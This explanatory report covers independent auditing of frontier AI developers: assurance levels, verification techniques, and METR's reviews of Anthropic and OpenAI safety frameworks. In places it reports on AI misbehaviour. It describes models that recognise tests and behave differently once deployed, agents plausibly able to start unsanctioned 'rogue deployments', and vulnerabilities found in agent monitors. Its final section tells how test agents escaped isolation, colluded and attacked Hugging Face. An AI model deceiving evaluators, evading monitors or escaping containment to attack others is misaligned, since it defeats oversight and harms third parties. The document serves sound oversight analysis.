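| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams with full access, and inspections at short notice | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

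The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the proposers themselves stress.

### What each level can rule out

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system. The auditor has *black-box* access, which means she can send requests and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Unlike a customer, she can also compare several saved versions, read the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see what a user could get if the filters failed. She also reads the documents the company gives her and interviews a few key staff about who reports to whom.

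An audit at this level should reveal a dangerous ability that standard tests can bring out, or a safeguard that fails in an obvious way. It won't reveal whether staff do what the documents describe, or whether the company has another system that nobody mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The proposal includes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

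Black-box testing may also become less informative as models improve. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception might recognise a test, behave well during it and behave differently once deployed. Its chain of thought may not show that it has recognised the test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have *white-box* access, a full view of the model's internal workings, so that they can alter these directly and see whether the behaviour changes, which an AAL-1 auditor can't do.

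At AAL-2, the auditor works for months and bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She has *gray-box* access, meaning she can see part of the model's internals. She repeats some of the company's tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers are using. She also reads the company's unredacted safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. She can catch sloppy practice, failures to follow policy in the areas she examines, and a company that reports only favourable results. She might conclude, for instance, that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. But she assumes that the areas she sampled represent the rest, and a company could still hide an entire training run from her.

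At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does unless someone gives a reason to exclude it. Automated tools monitor how models behave and how the company uses its computers, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. If something important changes, the certificate is suspended until the auditors have reassessed the company. A separate oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. The auditors should catch most concealment, including any large secret training run, but this still depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

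AAL-4 drops even those assumptions. The idea comes from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can, and its proposers think a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it. Several teams that share no tools or staff would check one another's results. They would take some chips apart to look for tampering, arrive unannounced, and pay whistleblowers who report hidden computers. Someone could still get past these checks with a method the teams had not thought of.

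The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Both levels largely rely on the company's honesty, but the main worry about self-declarations is that companies have a motive to overstate their safety. AAL-2 partly addresses this because an auditor who repeats tests can catch selective reporting, but a company determined to lie would face little risk of being caught below AAL-3.

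### When a correct finding misleads

Under the proposal, audits would cover whole companies to guard against what it calls *abstraction errors*. These occur when an auditor is right about what she examined, but she or her readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and finds that it answers 1% of requests for help with biological weapons. The chatbot receives 10,000 such requests a month, so it answers 100 of them. The developer also runs an unfiltered preview version for selected partners, which the auditor doesn't know about. The preview receives only 500 such requests a month but answers 60% of them, or 300. It accounts for about 5% of the dangerous requests but three-quarters of the dangerous answers. The auditor's 1% is accurate for the chatbot, but the rate for the company is 3.8% (400 out of 10,500).

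That mistake comes from auditing the best-behaved product, but an audit of the same chatbot can go wrong in other ways. The developer might loosen the filter a week after the auditor leaves. A user might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts and submit them in separate conversations, each of which would pass the test. Or a thief might copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without any filter.

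An auditor who tests only a company's public products could assess every one correctly and still miss risks from models used only internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its pilot assessment early that year examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge.

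The pilot took place during the period for which the proposers had forecast AAL-2, and it had some AAL-2 features, such as access to internal models. No official body assigns the levels, so whether the pilot reached AAL-2 is a matter of opinion.

### Checking without taking the company's word

The higher levels depend on methods that let an auditor confirm a claim without trusting whoever made it. The simplest is to re-run a sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results and the auditor repeats a random 20. If the developer misreported 20 of the 200, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 11%. If it misreported only two, the chance is 81%. Re-running is therefore likely to catch widespread carelessness but will probably miss one doctored result, unless the auditor deliberately includes the tests that matter most. It is the most practical of these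 methods because it requires access and computing power but no new technology.

Re-running a test proves little if the company gives the auditor one model and its customers another. To check for this, the auditor can compare the models' *statistical signatures* by sending both the same prompts many times and measuring how often each gives particular answers. If the audited model answers a prompt with "blue" 30% of the time and the deployed one does so 36% of the time, the gap could easily be chance with 100 answers from each. With 2,500 from each, it almost certainly means that something differs. The proposers think such techniques may eventually detect significant changes to a model's weights from outside, but consider the techniques' limits poorly understood. Researchers have done little to establish whether the same approach can reliably detect changes to a filter or to the standing instructions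 a company gives its model.

*Compute accounting* is a check for models that the auditor hasn't been told about. Training a large model takes a huge amount of computing, so the auditor compares how much computing a company's chips could have done with how much the company says they did. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records explain 68.4 million of them, the remaining 3.6 million are enough to run 5,000 chips all month. The auditor can then say that any secret training run was no larger than that, provided the company has no other chips. But some dangerous actions use almost no computing power. For example, anyone with the right access can disable a safety feature or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Compute accounting is also hard to do well, and under the proposal, auditors at the lower levels are expected to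 take a company's figures on trust.

All of this relies on records, which a company could alter before the auditor arrives. *Cryptographic provenance* makes alterations visible. For example, each log entry can be given a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If the auditor receives the latest fingerprint every day, the company can't rewrite last month's entries without producing a mismatch. Because the original entries could still be false or incomplete, AAL-4 also includes inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing anything else. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties such as fairness and privacy, but they still take too much computation for practical use at scale.

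Secure hardware addresses a different difficulty. The company doesn't want to give the auditor its model, and the auditor doesn't want to give the company her test questions, because it could train the model to pass them. A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The two sides can put the model and the questions into it and receive only the test results. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried this with software called PySyft on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which are built for AI work. By January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

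The more visible advances during the rest of 2026 came from giving people access, as in METR's pilot and the employee-like access that Anthropic began giving a METR team in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The proposal lists embedded auditors, which banking regulators already use, as a low-tech route to continuous monitoring. An embedded auditor can notice a new system without any cryptography, but she can't prove to an outsider that she has seen everything, as the most demanding level requires.

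### A narrower review of compliance

An audit at any of these levels can cover compliance, adequacy or both. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), which Brundage co-authored, explains how to review compliance alone.

No existing type of firm is well suited to carrying out compliance reviews of frontier AI developers. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance reviews and of keeping clients' information confidential, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well but, as of 2025, had never carried out such a review. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation or other specialists. This would fill the gaps in expertise but make it less clear who is responsible when the review misses something.

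The proposal sorts evidence into four kinds, according to how directly it shows what happened. If a company promised to test every model for biological risk before release, *structural* evidence, such as an organisation chart, would show that somebody is responsible for the tests. *Procedural* evidence, such as an approval email, would show that this person signed off a particular release. *Operational* evidence comes from watching staff work and interviewing them, and might reveal that the person signed before the results were in. *Technical* evidence, such as test results and system logs, would show when the test ran and what it found. The later kinds are more convincing but expose more of the company's secrets.

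This exposure is a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later exploited it to access sensitive data at the bank Capital One. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms.

The reviewer must also turn vague promises into something she can test, for instance by translating each one into specific controls. If a company promises that its safety case will stay accurate after a model's release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. Checking whether each control exists and works gives a clearer answer than asking whether the company kept its promise in general, but a company could hold every meeting and still have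 an outdated safety case. Much therefore depends on who chooses the controls, which in this proposal is the company or a firm it hires.

Interviews may reveal things that no document contains, and employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer what they haven't told their managers. But they may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or because their own wealth depends on a successful release. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would reduce the fear of retaliation but do little about the financial motive. A review's report could also help someone sue the company for negligence if it shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing.

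After the review, a company could publish nothing, announce only that the review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its plans for fixing what the reviewer found. Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three packages. In the "comprehensive" one, the reviewer uses all four kinds of evidence every twelve months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas and publishes the summary. In the "minimalist" one, an accounting firm reads high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to wait for the result before acting.

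### The case for internal audit

Even a comprehensive annual review leaves the company unexamined for most of the year. An internal audit team can fill much of that gap, especially if it reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Because the team works at the company every day, it is more likely than an outside auditor to know about an unannounced preview version or a filter that somebody loosened last week. It also reduces the risk of leaks, because fewer outsiders need to see sensitive material.

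Internal and outside checks can also support each other. Homewood and colleagues recommend that a company review itself first so that it can fix problems before the outside review. This makes the outside review cheaper, but it may hide failures that Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report even after the company has fixed them. The outside reviewer can avoid this by reading the company's internal reports, which Homewood and colleagues list among the reviewer's sources.

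Internal audit falls below the proposal's threshold of independence. Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and usually can't publish what they find. If the company's leaders are misleading the public, internal auditors can tell the board, but the public can't know whether they did. Internal audit is therefore more useful for helping a well-meaning company keep its promises than for proving to outsiders that it has.

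### Stopping at the lowest rung

Under the proposed scheme, a company could commission only an AAL-1 audit and truthfully announce that independent experts had audited it. The proposers concede that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit by some other fields' standards, but they include it because it provides more evidence than self-assessment. That is a reasonable start for a new profession, but many readers will take the word "audit" to mean more than AAL-1 provides.

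In the earlier example, 60 of 100 developers comply with their frameworks. Suppose 95% of compliant developers and 60% of non-compliant ones would pass an AAL-1 audit. A pass should then raise a reader's belief that a developer complies from 60% to about 70%. A reader who assumes the audit was as strict as the one in that example, which only 20% of non-compliant developers pass, will raise it to 88%, an increase almost three times as large as the AAL-1 pass justifies. A non-compliant developer also has a good reason not to seek a stricter audit, which would cost more and which it would probably fail.

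Technology companies already advertise that they have passed audits for the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001 while keeping the reports confidential. Homewood and colleagues expect that an AI developer would likewise gain some reputation just by announcing a review, although the announcement would give outsiders very little assurance. METR has turned down this kind of credit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect whether the companies released the models.

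As a partial answer, the proposers say every audit report should state its level, scope and exclusions, and the public should get at least a summary. If readers understood the levels, Grossman's argument about the box of apples would apply. A company that said only that it had passed an audit would reveal that it had stopped at AAL-1, because a company with an AAL-2 audit would have said so. Companies would then have a reason to seek a higher level, but only if readers knew the scale and auditors applied it consistently. To keep auditors consistent, the proposers want a nonprofit oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit created under American law to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. Companies would still have no such reason to seek AAL-3, since nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3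 audit and lacking one therefore reveals nothing.

METR's pilot shows how hard it can be to give readers that information while access is voluntary. METR discloses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor very relevant. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to open up, and METR stands by its conclusions. But if a company can withdraw quietly, readers can't treat its absence as bad news, and if assessors avoid comparisons, a company gains less by doing better than its rivals. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

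Publication terms vary even within one company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, can publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic has removed from a report and say whether it agrees with the removal. A company with only the lowest tier could truthfully claim to work with independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a wider concern among researchers that developers can influence reviews by restricting publication and access.

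Anthropic's arrangement with METR also shows that a company may go well beyond the minimum, and beyond what the Accord requires, without a law that compels it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks these plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Customers could require more, and the proposers want governments to specify an assurance level when they buy AI for health or defence. A developer that stopped at AAL-1 could then lose a contract that required AAL-2.

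## Anthropic's framework and its outside reviewers

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Since October 2025, METR and others have reviewed some of the company's risk assessments and published their disagreements.

Under the current version of the policy, 3.4, Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its specialists draft a *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board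 and the trust need to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway.

### Promises revised before they fell due

The early RSP consisted largely of promises that if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic loosened several of these promises shortly before it would have had to keep them.

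In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tier of protections by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the first such model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025 without a public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had also promised. According to its change log, Anthropic dropped the 2023 commitment in March 2025, less than two months before the release, because it said dangerous capabilities don't come in discrete levels.

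On 14 May 2025, just before the same release, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk from such a model comes from large numbers of users getting unfiltered answers, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. That may well be right, but because the company lowered the standard shortly before it would have had to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it would have found the argument convincing a year earlier.

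The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
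- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match their safety measures, and wait if it can't.

Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is probably when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as version 3.1 made explicit, but it hasn't promised to.

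Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. An honest weak promise is more informative than a strong one that will be dropped under pressure, but people who relied on the original promise between 2023 and 2026 didn't know it was one that would be dropped.

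The promise was also becoming more likely to be needed. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the RSP's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To its credit, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks, although the policy required a case of that kind only for models above the threshold.

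Anthropic wrote a document separate from the RSP, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's SB 53. According to Gallagher, the company published it shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the more detailed promises, which are in the RSP, remain voluntary.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review only if the report both covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted in its public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The trust gained that power in April 2026, and the reviews it requests can be private. Otherwise, review is optional, even for a heavily redacted report on less capable models. Anthropic says it is working towards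 making comprehensive, public reviews a regular practice.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if the company is making, or expects to make, two years' worth of progress in one, plausibly because of AI, and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust believes the missing information would prevent an outsider from meaningfully judging its conclusions.

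A company that underestimates its models can therefore exempt itself from the review that might correct the mistake. Employees provide some protection, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version omits too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report.

Anthropic also revised the research threshold that July, making clear that it isn't crossed unless the overall pace of progress rises. Suppose its models normally improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Other sources of progress then slow down, so the figure would fall to 5 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

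When review is required, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were justified. It chooses the reviewer with the trust's approval, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the reviewer's conclusions before going ahead with a model.

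Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party compliance review about once a year. The review covers the policy's main procedures but not substantive outcomes, such as whether the company was right to call a risk low.

### Departures the company has disclosed

In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late and replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some of its evaluations omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged the risk minimal in each case. It often responded by relaxing the rule, for instance by extending the interval between evaluations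 from three months to six.

More seriously, Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content. Anthropic promises in its RSP to maintain these classifiers. Because of the gap, it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

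Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other problems in the same document. Some AI agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while having access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' chain of thought to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less useful for catching misbehaviour. The policy requires the company to report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described, though these problems aren't necessarily breaches of the policy.

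This list is a reason to take the Risk Reports seriously, because a company interested only in its image would be unlikely to have volunteered it. But the gap in the filters shows that a sincere declaration can be wrong for months, and readers still can't tell what Anthropic has missed.

### What the reviewers found

METR's first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe, and rated it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic presented the report as practice for obligations its policy might later impose. METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Its non-public evidence came from Anthropic, except for METR's own earlier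 measurements of the models' abilities.

The second review, published in March 2026, covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places. A machine-written summary on the news site PulseAugur lists METR's main concerns as undetected misbehaviour and models that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and expected the public one to be updated to match the revision (METR, 2026).

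METR also published the results of a more adversarial exercise that month. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026, when METR concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its rating of the catastrophic risk from automated research as low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and coarse questions, and earlier METR research that found people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR's conclusion took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. The risk could still have been low, even if the report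 didn't adequately support that rating. The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of the same February report. By October, it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. An independent check is especially valuable there because Anthropic had found the gap in its filters in that area. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

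METR reviewed two other parts of the August report on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments without altering its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. Even an unused veto can weaken such a review, because readers would probably never hear about a review the company had blocked.

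### Eleven weeks of access and heavy redaction

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research far more thoroughly. It studied internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

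METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe they had. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed, judging from her colleagues' findings and the RSP (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

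A model that crossed that threshold would count as highly capable, which is one of the two conditions for compulsory review. METR was therefore questioning the judgement that had left this review optional, and it could do so only because Anthropic had invited it to.

The evidence came from a second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three that it hadn't released. Since October 2025, the scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the change. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up,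 according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that figure. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

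After such heavy redaction, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from a reassuring answer and has published unwelcome ones. Its agreement that the risk was low is more credible because it had rejected the company's argument in May.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in response that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to Scripps News. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say by how much.

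The outside review of the August declaration came out on 5 November, 83 days after the Risk Report. When a review is compulsory, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. Almost three months is long enough to train a successor model, and Anthropic had finished training two more internal models since July. METR's second report, however, covered the period up to October.

### Six assessors inside the company

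The reviews so far had been separate projects, each with its own terms. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. The first step of his plan was to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this and set out three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October |
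|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

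Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, though it generally tries to share architectural details when they really matter. The six are also kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

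Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. These terms limit the company more than those for the November reports, from which it could remove anything non-public. How much more depends on the categories. If one of them covers whatever might help a competitor, Anthropic could remove much the same evidence from the next report as it could from the November ones.

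Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulation. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they harm the public. As with bank examiners, the main advantage of an embedded team is that it can watch staff make decisions instead of depending on documents written afterwards, so the company can't count on the audit arriving too late to cover its present conduct.

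Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people with an employee's access will also face an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their time keeping up. He would treat the placement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether the team grows as the company's models improve. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic, calling the placement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

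The difference in power seems more important. Regulators appoint bank examiners and the law gives them access, so a bank can't replace an examiner it finds difficult. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. METR's donors make it less dependent than a firm that relies on audit fees, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it needs access to do this work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR's published criticism suggests this hasn't kept it quiet so far. A less established evaluator that hoped for promotion from the first tier might find it harder to criticize a company bluntly.

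Days before the announcement, Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. CNA cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. The final terms for METR support this, since they include no veto. But the underlying conflict remains, because the same facts can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication.

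By late November, METR had listed no report from the embedded team among its publications, so the promise of publication without a veto was still untested. METR had published both of its reviews of the August Risk Report after the announcement, but neither came from the placement. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before the placement and didn't have the new access, and McCandlish described the project on research speed as separate too.

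As with METR's earlier pilot, the placement's AI Assurance Level is open to interpretation. It was most plausibly set up to provide AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3. The team's continuous presence and broad access to internal systems go beyond the sampling that AAL-2 requires. But the team lacks routine access to model architecture, so it doesn't have the full view inside every model that defines AAL-3. The announced terms also lack AAL-3's automated monitoring, suspendable certificate and separate oversight body. Until the team publishes, outsiders can assess only what access it has been given, not how thoroughly it has used that access.

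## OpenAI's framework and its outside assessors

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in at least some circumstances. OpenAI makes no comparable promise in its Preparedness Framework, and outsiders take part only if the company decides they should. But in July 2026 a test of OpenAI's models got out of control, and outside researchers were able to examine part of what had happened. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive promised independent evaluators much the same access as employees.

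### From test results to a decision

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability in version 2 of the framework, from April 2025: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also lists "Research Categories", worrying abilities that it studies without setting thresholds. One is undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving or colluding with the systems that oversee the model.

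Before a release, staff run automated tests and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, staff describe the safeguards and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework applies to a model.

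Everyone below the board who judges compliance works for OpenAI. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the group's leadership rotates every year, which a spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But by then the team that ran the framework's day-to-day work had lost two leaders in about nine months.

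If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires of itself, as long as it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and remains more protective than the competitor. For models at the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but because it writes the specification, it also decides when the halt ends.

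In the first, "Beta" version of the framework, OpenAI said that its Preparedness team would help coordinate "third-party auditing". Version 2 is more conditional about outside assessment. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if it thinks a release warrants this and if testing is "available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of the model's safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek an outside expert's opinion. All of these checks concern a particular model and its safeguards, not whether OpenAI has followed the framework.

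OpenAI used this discretion for GPT-5, arranging outside assessments of areas including deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work independently for long periods. In May 2026, it described third-party evaluations as critical to safety in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The day before, it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws and covers risks including loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

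### A test that escaped its limits

Early in July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that involve breaking into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over several days.

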